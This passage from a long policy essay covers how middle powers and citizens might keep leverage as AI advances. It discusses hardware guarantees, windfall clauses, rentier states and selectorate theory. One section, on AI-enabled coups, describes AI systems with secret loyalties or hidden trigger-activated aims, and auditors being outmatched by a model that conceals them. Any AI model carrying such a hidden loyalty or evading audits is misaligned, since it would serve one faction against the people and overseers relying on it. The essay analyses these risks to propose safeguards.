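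Forethought expects middle powers to have less leverage the longer they wait, so it wants them to start now by asking to see the specifications of AI systems that the US government uses.

### Restraint that other states can check

Patell and Guest write mainly about America's adversaries, which might start a war if they expected the United States to use AI to threaten their survival. But the measures Patell and Guest suggest could also reassure weaker allies.

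The commitment problem is especially hard here because a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer.

A gesture of goodwill, even one that requires a large sacrifice, is weak evidence of restraint here. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a restrained American government and 30 to an aggressive one, which could go on to conquer its rivals. The aggressive government would be willing to make any sacrifice that the restrained one would make. A penalty that falls only on a conqueror works better. If conquest is worth 20 to the aggressive government, a penalty of 25 for attacking is enough to deter it.

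A deposit is one way to create such a penalty. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. The deposit would have to be very large and keep growing. If a deposit worth 5% of American output today stayed the same size while the economy grew by 30% a year, it would be worth less than 0.4% of output after ten years. A much stronger United States might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its victim.

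Other measures need no new technology. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, and the Department of Defense could tell Congress more about secret weapons programmes that use AI. The wording of such laws matters, because a narrow definition of conflict could exclude a quick attack by machines. A bill from 2014, for example, counted combat as a significant armed conflict only if it involved members of the armed forces and either lasted more than a week or was expected by the president to do so.

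Patell and Guest think that any single measure would probably be inadequate. Even a combination might not reassure a country that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But most governments are much less certain, and modest additional reassurance might be enough to prevent a war.

Weaker states could get better evidence of how AI chips are used from the chips themselves than from promises. *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) study of hardware guarantees describes AI chips that come with a second, secure processor inside a tamper-proof case. This processor could report what the chip was doing or block certain uses, such as training runs above an agreed size. Two blocs that didn't trust each other could each supply one secure processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Smaller countries could then trust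 the chips as long as they believed the blocs weren't colluding.

Such chips could support either of two guarantees. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep any state from getting far ahead in AI, for example by capping training runs, making the leader share its models, or giving each bloc a veto over the others' computing. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader pull ahead but stop it from building weapons that threaten other states. Leaders would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee because they could keep their lead. Aarne and Petrie think lagging states may do better to demand a balance of power while they still have leverage, because they would be too far behind to negotiate a new agreement by the time someone was developing a weapon the first one hadn't foreseen.

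Inspectors would need to catch anyone who tampered with the chips in the factory. If they test a random share $p$ of all chips and someone has altered $n$ of them, the chance of testing at least one altered chip is

$1-(1-p)^n$

If inspectors test one chip in a thousand at random, their chance of testing at least one altered chip is 63% if there are 1,000 altered chips and over 99% if there are 5,000, but only about 10% if there are 100. Random tests could therefore expose a secret project to train a large model, which would need thousands of chips. They would be much less likely to stop someone from smuggling a finished model out of the system, which might take only one altered chip.

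If members could change the rules on the chips only by agreement, no state could abandon those rules overnight. A state with its own chip factories could still leave by producing unrestricted chips, but the others would have time to respond. Hardware guarantees are therefore more likely than most promises to survive a large lead. They would fail badly if one state secretly found a way around the rules while everyone else still had to obey them. Patell and Guest also note that the technology could take several more years to develop, and a fast transition might not allow that long.

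### Sharing with countries that have no leverage

Most low-income countries have little to trade for access to advanced AI and depend on others choosing to share. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Companies will probably find this promise easiest to make early, while each still thinks it is unlikely to have to pay.

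Suppose a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on profits between 1% and 10%. With world output at $123.6 trillion, a company that earned $200 billion a year would pay less than $1 billion. A company that earned $2.5 trillion would pay about $264 billion, more than all official development aid in 2024. That $264 billion would be enough to give each person in the 58 low-income countries in the IMF's figures about $160 a year.

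If an AI company promised to share its profits with people in weaker states, nobody in those states could enforce the promise. The company's own government could tax the profits first or forbid the payments, and the owners could change the terms. OpenAI once capped what its investors could earn, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent, but removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. Payments like these would also leave people dependent on whoever was paying. Skills training, power stations and open-weight models would be harder to take back than a promise of payments.

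UN efforts are much smaller so far. Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with AI skills and computing power. That is less than $2 for each person in the low-income group.

Once one state had pulled far ahead, it could easily keep sharing, but generosity would be its only reason to do so.

### Which strategy suits which future

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a government's strategy should depend on how fast frontier AI improves and on how much better the best systems are than cheap or open alternatives. Together these give four possible futures. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, because the leading companies have learned to protect their methods from copying and the United States has kept its lead in chips. The table's combinations for the other three futures are inferred from their names, and its last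 column is a judgement about which proposals would work best in each future.

| Future | Progress | Gap | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Trading supplies for access, and demanding early checks on the leader |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Trading for access, or a joint model with time to catch up |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Using cheap models quickly, with help for countries that can't keep pace |
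| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Using cheap models widely, since a joint model would add little |

A chokepoint is a part of the supply chain that the leaders can't do without. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that controlling one helps in almost every future, and most in those where AI most threatens middle powers. A government can therefore invest in one before it knows which future is coming, as Taiwan did when it put money into semiconductors in the early 1980s.

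Where the gap is small, using AI well matters more than owning it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* argues that middle powers can still compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This advice is risky if the gap might grow later, because a country that had rebuilt its public services around foreign AI would have much more to lose if its supplier cut it off.

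### Existing groups and the sceptics' case

The main new groups have formed around the superpowers. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI, with partners including Japan and South Korea. India joined in February 2026. Pax Silica's members help supply the leader, as they would under Forethought's plan, but this did not guarantee them access, because the American order of June 2026 applied to all foreign users. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai, and promised to share AI with developing countries. This may give poorer states a second supplier to bargain with.

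Weaker states have more of a voice at the UN. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss rules. Both deal only with civilian AI, so neither covers the weapons that small states have most reason to fear. Switzerland plans to host the next global AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Twenty countries and the EU also issued a joint statement on AI in October 2026, but a statement does little to protect anyone unless the signatories would face consequences for breaking it.

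Sceptics think middle powers are too dependent and too divided to achieve much. Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. He was writing about a November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen, where the presidents of the United States, China and Russia reached no significant agreement.

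The Atlantic Council's *Don’t fall for the middle-power mirage* (2026) expects middle powers to keep working with both superpowers even though they trust neither. The United States used to tolerate a good deal of independence in its allies, but it recently threatened Canada with a 100% tariff if Canada went ahead with a trade deal with China. The political scientist Michael Beckley, quoted in Drezner's *The Middle Power Dilemma?*, argues that middle powers have become more visible because they are more exposed, not more powerful. He thinks it is harder for them to bargain for aid and weapons now than in the Cold War, when both superpowers wanted their allegiance.

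The Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) is more hopeful about cooperation, but it too expects shifting groups that work on particular issues rather than a united front, because middle powers have different interests and values. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, thinks many middle-power governments are making mistakes because they haven't grasped how fast AI is advancing.

Division would do more damage to a ban on superintelligence, which needs many governments to act together, than to a plan to withhold chips and equipment, which needs only a few to cooperate. Those few states have the most leverage over American AI, but they include Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which would be taking some of the greatest risks by using it because they rely on the United States to help defend them.

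## Whether rulers will still need their people, and what protects people if not

A government can get good terms from the leaders in AI and still leave its own people less safe. The systems that help it resist foreign pressure could also make it less dependent on the people it governs. Rulers have usually had to share some wealth and power because they needed others to fight, run offices, do the work and pay taxes. The case that AI will end this has four premises:

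1. Rulers share power largely because they need soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers.
2. AI and robots could do the work of the first three, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages.
3. A ruler who can do without people has less reason to share anything with them.
4. The rights people already have will not last once that reason is gone.

The third premise follows from Emerson's rule, because people lose leverage over a ruler who has found a substitute for them. The second premise is a forecast. Past governments differed widely in how much they needed their people, so history offers some evidence on the first and fourth premises.

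The Intelligence Curse, an essay series, argues that governments look after ordinary people because people bring in money and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. AI could weaken either reason without weakening the other, so it helps to consider them separately.

### How many backers a ruler needs

Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003, explains whom rulers choose to reward. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) describes the theory's four groups: the leader, the residents (everyone in the country), the selectorate (everyone who might influence the choice of leader), and the winning coalition (the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs). A challenger tries to win over coalition members with a better offer, and the leader loses power if any of them prefers it.

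Suppose a ruler has $100 million and needs $W$ backers. He can divide the money among them, or he can spend it on clean water, which is worth $500 to every person in the country. The backers prefer the water only if

$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{W} < 500, \quad \text{so} \quad W > 200{,}000$

| Backers needed | Cash for each backer | What the backers prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | $20 | Clean water |
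| 200,000 | $500 | Either |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | Cash |
| 100 | $1,000,000 | Cash |

In a country of 10 million people, the water would be worth $5 billion in total, fifty times what it costs. A ruler with 10,000 backers would still hand out the cash, because his backers would leave him for a challenger who did.

Backers are also more loyal when the coalition is small compared with the selectorate. If a challenger needs 10,000 backers and can choose them from 5 million people, someone who helps him to power can't be confident of keeping a place in his coalition afterwards. The current ruler can therefore pay his backers less and keep more for himself.

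According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on a much smaller coalition. It adds that a regime could make its AI supporters permanently loyal far more easily than its human ones, so its values might last for a very long time.

In a democracy, the number of backers a leader needs depends on the election rules, and AI doesn't change those. A president who needs half the voters today will still need half of them when robots do all the work. But those rules only work if someone can force a president who loses to leave office. If the police and army are machines that take orders from him, he may need far fewer backers than the constitution says.

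Even a ruler with very few backers may pay for public goods if they make his people more productive, since he can tax what they earn. In the 2003 model, a leader's budget has to satisfy

$R + Nr\phi(g) \geq pg + Wz$

The left side is income. $R$ is money that doesn't depend on the population, such as oil revenue. The other term is tax at rate $r$ on what $N$ residents produce, and they produce more when there are more public goods, $g$. The right side is spending on public goods at price $p$ and on a private payment $z$ to each backer.

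If clean water raises each person's earnings by $500, a 2% tax on the increase recovers the $100 million. At any higher rate, a selfish ruler with 100 backers would pay for the water because it would leave more money to share with them. AI could remove this reason for providing clean water too. If people earn nothing because machines do their jobs, making them healthier brings in no extra tax.

### What oil income did to governments

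Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and oil-rich countries are the main example.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and found strong evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Since 1960, no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico has successfully become a democracy. A meta-analysis of 29 studies also found that oil reduced democracy.

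The effect seems to have appeared only after the 1970s, perhaps because many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies around then. If so, AI profits would reduce rulers' dependence on their people most where the government itself collects those profits.

Not everyone accepts that oil hinders democracy. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) reports that Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that depending on natural resources does not undermine democratisation. Bad government might also make a country dependent on oil by driving away every other industry. Ross replies that bad government drives away oil companies as well. Rich democracies have about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as developing countries. This is a good answer to the claim that dictatorship causes oil wealth, but it doesn't rule out a third factor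 that causes both. Many of the countries with the most oil and no democracy are neighbours in the Middle East and North Africa, so they may share such a factor.

Oil probably helps dictators stay in power. The reason matters for the argument about AI, but Ross finds no agreement on it. Oil might work by freeing rulers from the need to tax, or by paying for secret police.

Ahmed, Schwab and Werker studied what happened when such income stopped. In the 1970s, oil producers gave large sums to poorer governments because they couldn't spend all their new wealth at home. Ahmed and colleagues note that after the money ended, some of those governments eventually became democratic and others did not. Needing taxpayers again was evidently not enough by itself to make a government democratic.

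### Norway, Oman and Qatar

Norway has plenty of oil and is one of the best-governed countries. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy for over sixty years, with honest officials and working courts. The Intelligence Curse cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Ross likewise reports that oil mainly stops dictatorships from becoming democracies, and that there is less evidence that it destroys existing democracies.

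This is good evidence against the fourth premise, since it shows that strong institutions can survive a large unearned income. But no democracy, including Norway, has ever had a government that needed almost nothing from its people. Oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, compared with about 75% in Saudi Arabia, and Norwegians still staff the hospitals and the army and pay most of the taxes.

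Oman is a harder case for the argument because it was never a democracy. It and Equatorial Guinea had similar income from natural resources per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. (So *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, is wrong to list Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.)

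Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From rents to welfare*, attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's sultans were fighting a left-wing movement that wanted to overthrow them, and used schools and clinics to win over its supporters. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers generally prefer to keep the money but will give up part of a large income to avoid losing all of it.

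To test this, they compared oil-rich countries that faced an organised movement to overthrow the government with those that didn't. Over the 15 years after such a threat began, secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the threatened countries. The results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements did not have this effect, perhaps because governments treat them as a military problem. Threats to governments without oil, which had less money to give away, did not have it either.

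The Omani government hardly needed its people's taxes, but it gave them schools and clinics because they could endanger the sultan. *The Intelligence Curse* accepts this but doubts that such a threat would work against a government with advanced AI, which could spot nearly every plot and use drones against an armed uprising. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), by contrast, expects AI to make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI moves easily across borders, out of the reach of any one security service, and would leave many citizens unemployed and aggrieved. The second reason seems weak if machines have replaced the ruler's police too.

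In Qatar, roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do nearly all the private-sector work and have few political rights. Citizens, whose labour matters much less, get free health care and secure government jobs. The country can't run without migrant workers, but it can replace any one of them with another from abroad. Being useful protects people only if they are hard to replace, and AI would make nearly everyone easier to replace.

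### Why more people got the vote

The historian Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) builds on his account. The history of voting partly supports Tilly's argument. In the last year of the First World War, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, to men aged 19 or 20 who had served in the war, and to most women over 30. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

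But many people whose rulers needed them were still denied full political rights. Prussia introduced conscription in 1814 and until 1918 gave more weight to the votes of people who paid more tax. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet Southern states kept most of them from voting until 1965. The Soviet Union depended on tens of millions of soldiers and workers. It built them schools and hospitals, as selectorate theory would predict for a ruler who profits from productive people, but did not let them choose their government freely until its last years. Women in New Zealand, by contrast, won the vote in 1893 although no war had made them newly useful.

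The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson think that European elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. In their account, the vote solved a commitment problem, because a promise of higher spending might not outlast the unrest, while poorer people who had the vote could protect their gains later. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, also economists, think many members of the British elite wanted a larger electorate because politicians would then have to compete by offering clean water and sewers instead of favours. This reverses the $100 million example, since here the backers choose to raise $W$.

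The first premise is therefore partly right. Dependence made rights easier to win, particularly when people could also organise and threaten to withhold what the government needed. But dependence alone was not enough to win the vote, and people sometimes got it for other reasons.

### Coups without soldiers

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea and sent troops to the parliament. Lawmakers got inside and voted to end it less than three hours later. Some commanders later testified that they had been ordered to drag the lawmakers out and had not obeyed.

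In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let one person, or a very small group, seize a country without persuading anyone to help. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any were in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

Human helpers are also a risk to a plot. If it needs 500 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is less than 1%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance that nobody reports it is about 95%.

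Forethought identifies three things that would make such a coup more likely. First, an AI workforce could be openly loyal to one leader. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him, and in a crisis with a rival they could be deployed before anyone had decided what they should do if his orders were illegal. A coup wouldn't require a fully automated army, since a few battalions have often been enough when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

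AI could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might replace his engineers with AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would design later ones, and the loyalty could eventually reach the systems that armies buy. Researchers have built models whose true aims stay hidden until a trigger appears. These models are crude, and today it would be hard to build hidden aims into a major model without colleagues noticing.

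Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. They could use it to hack an automated army, to design weapons and build them in secret, or to plan a slower takeover within the law. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them.

| Risk factor | Main safeguards proposed | What could defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to a leader | Train AI to obey the law. Divide command of military AI so that nobody controls enough of it for a coup. | A leader uses an emergency to demand obedience |
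| Secret loyalties | Let independent auditors examine the model, its training data and the code. Buy military AI from several developers. | The developer's AI is much better at hiding a loyalty than the auditors' AI is at finding it |
| Exclusive access | Share strong capabilities with auditors, legislators of all main parties and other trusted groups. Avoid a single national AI project. | Governments keep dangerous capabilities secret for security reasons |

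Some of the detailed measures are simple. A company can record a digital fingerprint of a model right after training and store it in several places, so that anyone can later check whether the model has changed. Different human teams can control different stages of development. Autonomous weapons could have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement. Forethought more tentatively suggests forbidding these weapons to fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic rebellion.

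The third row of the table contains a conflict. An AI that can design weapons or break into banks is dangerous if many people have it, but also, in a different way, if only one person does. The restrictions on Claude Mythos, for example, left a small number of people with better AI than everyone else. Forethought suggests sharing such abilities among several groups that watch one another, which seems sensible but would be slow to arrange in an emergency.

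A leader who wants a coup can remove the safeguards first. Forethought replies that other powerful people would resist the removal of some of these, and that many leaders seize power only if an easy opportunity comes up. The safeguards would probably do a lot to stop opportunists, but less to stop a popular head of state who had decided on a coup years in advance and had his party's support.

### AI that obeys the law

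Training AI to follow the law is meant to replace the protection people get when soldiers and officials refuse illegal orders. It could work better in one respect, because all copies of a well-trained model would refuse together, whereas each soldier has to decide without knowing what the others will do. But having every copy act alike also makes mistakes far more serious, because one flaw in the training would give a plotter control of the whole army.

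The law is also an imperfect guide for AI. When Adolf Hitler tried to seize power by force in Munich in November 1923, the police stopped him, and law-following robot police would have done the same. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. After that, the robots would have had to obey his decrees, unless they judged that the vote was invalid because the government had arrested opposition members and filled the chamber with its own armed men. Forethought admits that nobody knows how AI should act when different authorities disagree about what is legal.

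Some steps towards a coup might not be illegal. For example, there may be no specific law against a company giving its AI a secret loyalty, so developers would need to ban that separately. In a dictatorship, an AI that obeys the law would mostly be obeying the dictator, because the dictator controls the law.

Developers and legislators have adopted a few measures of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares Claude to one of the many people whose help a seizure of power has always needed. A California law that took effect the same month protects employees of large AI companies who report serious dangers, and requires the companies to publish their safety plans. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss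 of control, but doesn't mention coups.

Forethought puts particular hope in contracts, because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself. An early test came in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic didn't change its terms, but the result was not encouraging, because the government could look for another supplier.

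### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control of their societies even if nobody tries to take it. They point out that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people choose what to buy and whom to vote for, and partly because these systems can't function without people. The second reason gets less attention, and AI could remove it even if people kept all their formal rights.

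A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't, so even owners who would rather keep their workers have to do the same. As people earn a smaller share of income, their spending has less effect on what firms make. Culture could change in a similar way if AI wrote most of the news, songs and arguments, because ideas could then spread without appealing to many people or doing them any good. Governments would need fewer officials and soldiers and would collect less tax from wages.

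People who lose out in the economy normally turn to the government for help, and a government could tax AI companies and share the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who once had wages as well as votes would then have to rely on their votes alone, at a time when the government had less need to listen to them.

A town's elected council might have AI draft its budget. The council could reject the draft, but no councillor understands it well enough to write another, and towns that write their own budgets are falling behind. So the council approves the draft every year. Each decision is reasonable, and no one breaks a law or wants to weaken the council.

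If a town council lets AI write its budgets, whether this counts as a catastrophe depends on whether the town could reverse the decision. People often delegate decisions and take them back when they go badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of restoring it. That is a demanding condition, and we can't tell whether a society has met it by measuring how much work AI does. A better check would be for the council to write one budget in five without AI, to see whether it still can.

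The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds in many gradual scenarios. Mass unemployment could instead lead to strikes, riots or a change of government that stopped the process halfway. Such interruptions seem quite likely if people notice what is happening while their work still matters. Because comfortable people rarely riot, interruptions are less likely if living standards rise throughout.

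### Reasons to expect people to keep their position

Pensioners produce little that anyone pays for, yet they keep their homes and savings. They vote in large numbers, and workers support them partly because they expect to be old themselves. A government that stopped paying pensions would frighten everyone who was still working. A whole population could also retire on its shares in AI companies, but if nobody worked, that fear would no longer restrain the government.

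The owners of AI companies would still want courts to protect property, and confiscating small holdings tends to make large owners nervous. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, and those systems might want the same protection. This shared interest gives ordinary shareholders some safety, but not much if the ruler can single them out. In 1972 Idi Amin expelled Uganda's Asian minority and seized its property, even though the minority ran much of the country's trade. The economy suffered badly afterwards.

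People may also stay useful for a long time by working with AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects human workers to compete first with teams of people and AI rather than with AI alone, which would delay the loss of leverage. But the paper adds that if such teams win because they are faster, and the people in them increasingly let the AI decide, important work could drift away from what people value while people still hold the jobs.

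Some jobs may always need a human because customers want one. Parents, for example, will probably keep preferring human teachers. The Intelligence Curse argues that this preference won't keep teachers employed if governments have no reason to pay for schools and parents have no money. That goes too far, since parents who own shares could pay teachers themselves. But people who are useful only to one another have no leverage over a ruler, because the ruler loses nothing if they stop working.

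Competition among AI suppliers protects people better against a coup than against gradual disempowerment. With five equally good developers, no single company can plant a secret loyalty in every system, and each can help audit the others. But having five suppliers instead of one does little for a worker whom AI replaces, and strong competition forces firms to automate sooner. The dispute over Claude also shows that a government can turn to a competitor when a developer refuses its request.

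Voters can act early, while the economy and the army still depend on them. This is probably the best reply to the whole argument, because democracies would only need to do now what Norway did before its oil money arrived. But much could go wrong before they act. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that labour-replacing AI will make those who already have power more effective and harder to remove.

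AI might also make voters easier to steer. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change people's opinions. The elite does best by keeping the public evenly divided. If opinion is split 51 to 49, it can reverse the majority by persuading about 2% of voters, but at 90 to 10 it has to persuade over 40%. Cheaper persuasion would move a society with a single elite towards an even split faster. The result is theoretical, and it is weaker when two elites compete, since a rival may want to pull opinion the other way.

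### Incomes and shares that a ruler could take back

Suppose people no longer earn wages and instead live on a share of what AI produces. One way to compare schemes for paying out that share is by whether a ruler who no longer needed the recipients could stop the payments.

| Scheme | How a ruler could withdraw it | How hard that would be |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed income from the budget | Change one law, or let inflation reduce its value | Easy |
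| Tax on AI profits or AI use | Keep the tax and spend it on something else | Easy |
| National fund that pays dividends | Cut the dividend or spend the fund | Fairly easy |
| Shares in each person's name | Confiscate them, or tax the dividends heavily | Harder, while courts are independent |

A guaranteed income does the most immediate good, but it is also the easiest protection to stop. In a democracy, recipients can vote out a government that cuts it, so it is about as secure as elections are. In an autocracy, it depends on how much the ruler fears unrest. Saudi Arabia announced more than $100 billion of new spending in early 2011, as uprisings spread through the region. After oil prices fell a few years later, several Gulf monarchies cut subsidies and raised taxes. Many academics had thought the monarchies couldn't do this without losing their people's loyalty, according to Rice University's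 *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019).

Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last once they exist, because cutting them gives opponents a cause to rally around. This can be true even though the Gulf rulers reduced benefits, since they did not abolish them and still had opponents to worry about.

*Position* proposes that governments start taxing AI by the token (the small piece of text that a language model reads or writes) before they lose the incentive to care for their citizens. The tax could pay for a guaranteed income, but it has a further problem, because a government that lives on it has become a rentier state. The Intelligence Curse suggests watching the share of revenue that comes from company taxes, which averaged 11.5% in rich countries in 2022, as a warning sign. A rising share alone wouldn't show whether citizens are losing their leverage or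 have just won a large tax on AI companies.

A national fund keeps the money apart from the yearly budget, but it would have to be enormous to replace wages. An American fund with as much money per person as Norway's would hold about $100 trillion, more than three times the country's yearly output. At a return of 3% after inflation, it could pay each person $9,000 a year. If AI made the economy many times larger, such a fund would be much easier to build.

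Alaska has had a smaller version since the 1970s. Its oil fund started paying every resident a yearly dividend in 1982, and the payment is very popular. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. This happened in a democracy where nearly all the adults who lost money could vote.

Shares in each person's own name are harder to take back, because a ruler has to seize property from millions of people and the courts may stop him. But people can still lose them. Russia gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies in 1992. Many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash, and within a few years a small group of businessmen owned much of the country's industry. A ban on selling the shares would prevent this but give the government more control over them. Small shareholders would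 also need real voting power, because otherwise whoever commands the AI could stop paying dividends.

*Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) found that sharing a large part of a country's oil money can prevent conflict, while sharing a small part can trigger it. It also found that direct payments to people prevented conflict better than payments to local governments. If AI income works the same way, a token dividend could leave a country less stable than no dividend.

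## Which protections should come first

Governments can't pursue every protection at once, and some protections conflict. Buying military AI from several suppliers, for example, guards against secret loyalties but gives inspectors more companies to watch. People who want to protect weaker parties disagree about whether to prefer one leading power or several, whether to restrict powerful AI or spread it, whether to slow its development, and whether to settle terms now or later.

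### One leader or several

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in *World Politics* (1958) that peace is most secure when one country is much stronger than the others. His case has three premises:

1. Much weaker countries won't attack the leader because they would lose.
2. The leader has little reason to attack because it can usually get its way without fighting.
3. The most dangerous time is when a dissatisfied country catches up with the leader, as Germany did with Britain before 1914.

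William Wohlforth similarly expected in 1999 that other countries would side with the United States, the only superpower, because nobody could doubt that it would win any dispute it joined.

The weak may gain little from this kind of peace. The leader gets its way because others give in, and in Fearon's model a state that would almost certainly lose a war can keep almost nothing.

Nuno Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, doubts that weak states would even get peace under a single superpower. He agrees that great powers can't fight each other if there is only one. But during the Cold War, a small country that the United States threatened could turn to the Soviet Union, as Cuba did. When there is only one superpower, a small country that defies it has no sponsor. The small country also can't be sure what the superpower intends, so it may build up its forces or try to change the status quo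 in its favour. The superpower may then go to war to stop it.

The table shows Monteiro's counts of wars between states. If six great powers exist in one year, he counts that as six great power years. The last column is the length of each period divided by its number of wars.

| Period | Great powers | Great power years at war | Wars involving a great power | Average time between those wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
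| 1816–1945 | Several | 18% | 33 | 3.9 years |
| 1946–1989 | Two | 16% | 3 | 15 years |
| 1990–2011 | One | 59% | 4 | 5.5 years |

From 1990 to 2011, the United States, then the only superpower, spent far more of its time at war than earlier great powers did. But a small state has more reason to care how often any great power goes to war, and by that measure the period was slightly more peaceful than the years before 1945 and much less peaceful than the Cold War. The counts understate war in both earlier periods because they leave out colonial conquests and proxy wars. The United States fought two of its four wars, over Kuwait and Kosovo, on behalf of a weaker party.

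Duck of Minerva's *Get Real! Chicago IR guys out in force* (2012) replies that America's recent wars have been less deadly than Vietnam, let alone the Second World War. Monteiro had already answered that it is hard to tell whether this is because there is only one superpower, since the United States also built its forces to keep casualties low. Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, also thinks that a world with one superpower is more peaceful than theorists predict.

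In a later summary of his argument in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro (2013) notes that the United States loses relatively little in wars with small countries. This is bad for those countries, because a weak state keeps what it has mainly through the losses a stronger state would suffer in taking it.

Monteiro's theory stops applying if the leading state gains control over how all other states behave abroad. A decisive strategic advantage would give it that control. How weaker states and people fared would then depend mainly on what the people in charge wanted.

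### Whether a secure ruler would be kinder

On the online forum LessWrong, Herd and cousin_it (2026), in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, debated what would happen if one person or a small group controlled an obedient superintelligence. Seth Herd is cautiously optimistic, for four reasons:

1. Most people wish others more good than harm.
2. Rulers have often behaved badly because they feared rivals, competed for resources or were badly informed.
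3. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would be safe, rich and well informed.
4. Such a ruler would therefore tend to act better, and would become a better person over time.

Herd still puts the risk of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain control. He thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, and he would prefer that nobody built such an AI until we understand it better.

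The forum user cousin_it replies that rulers treat people worse the more power they have over them. King Leopold II was good to Belgians while his agents brutalised the Congolese. Leopold needed people to collect rubber. A ruler with robots wouldn't, but he might still take people's land, as the early United States did to Native Americans, whose labour it didn't need. A ruler too rich to need anyone's land could still force his religion on people, or replace them with creatures he liked better.

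cousin_it also doesn't expect honest advice from the AI to help, because rulers want advisers who agree with them. Another forum user compares the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never faces a difficulty unless he requests one. Such a child seems unlikely to grow up well.

Herd answers that the ruler wouldn't have to grow wiser if he already cared even slightly more about people's happiness than about their suffering. He could tell the superintelligence to give everyone a good life and sacrifice almost nothing himself. But Herd concedes that sadistic people, probably under 1% of humanity, are overrepresented in positions of power.

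We can't test Herd's claim that security improves people against history, because no ruler has ever been completely secure. The claim has only indirect support from psychology. Leopold never visited the Congo and had little to fear from its people, but he was not kind to them. Even if Herd is right, everyone else would still depend on the goodwill of whoever held power, like the slave with a gentle master in Pettit's example.

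### What several powers would add

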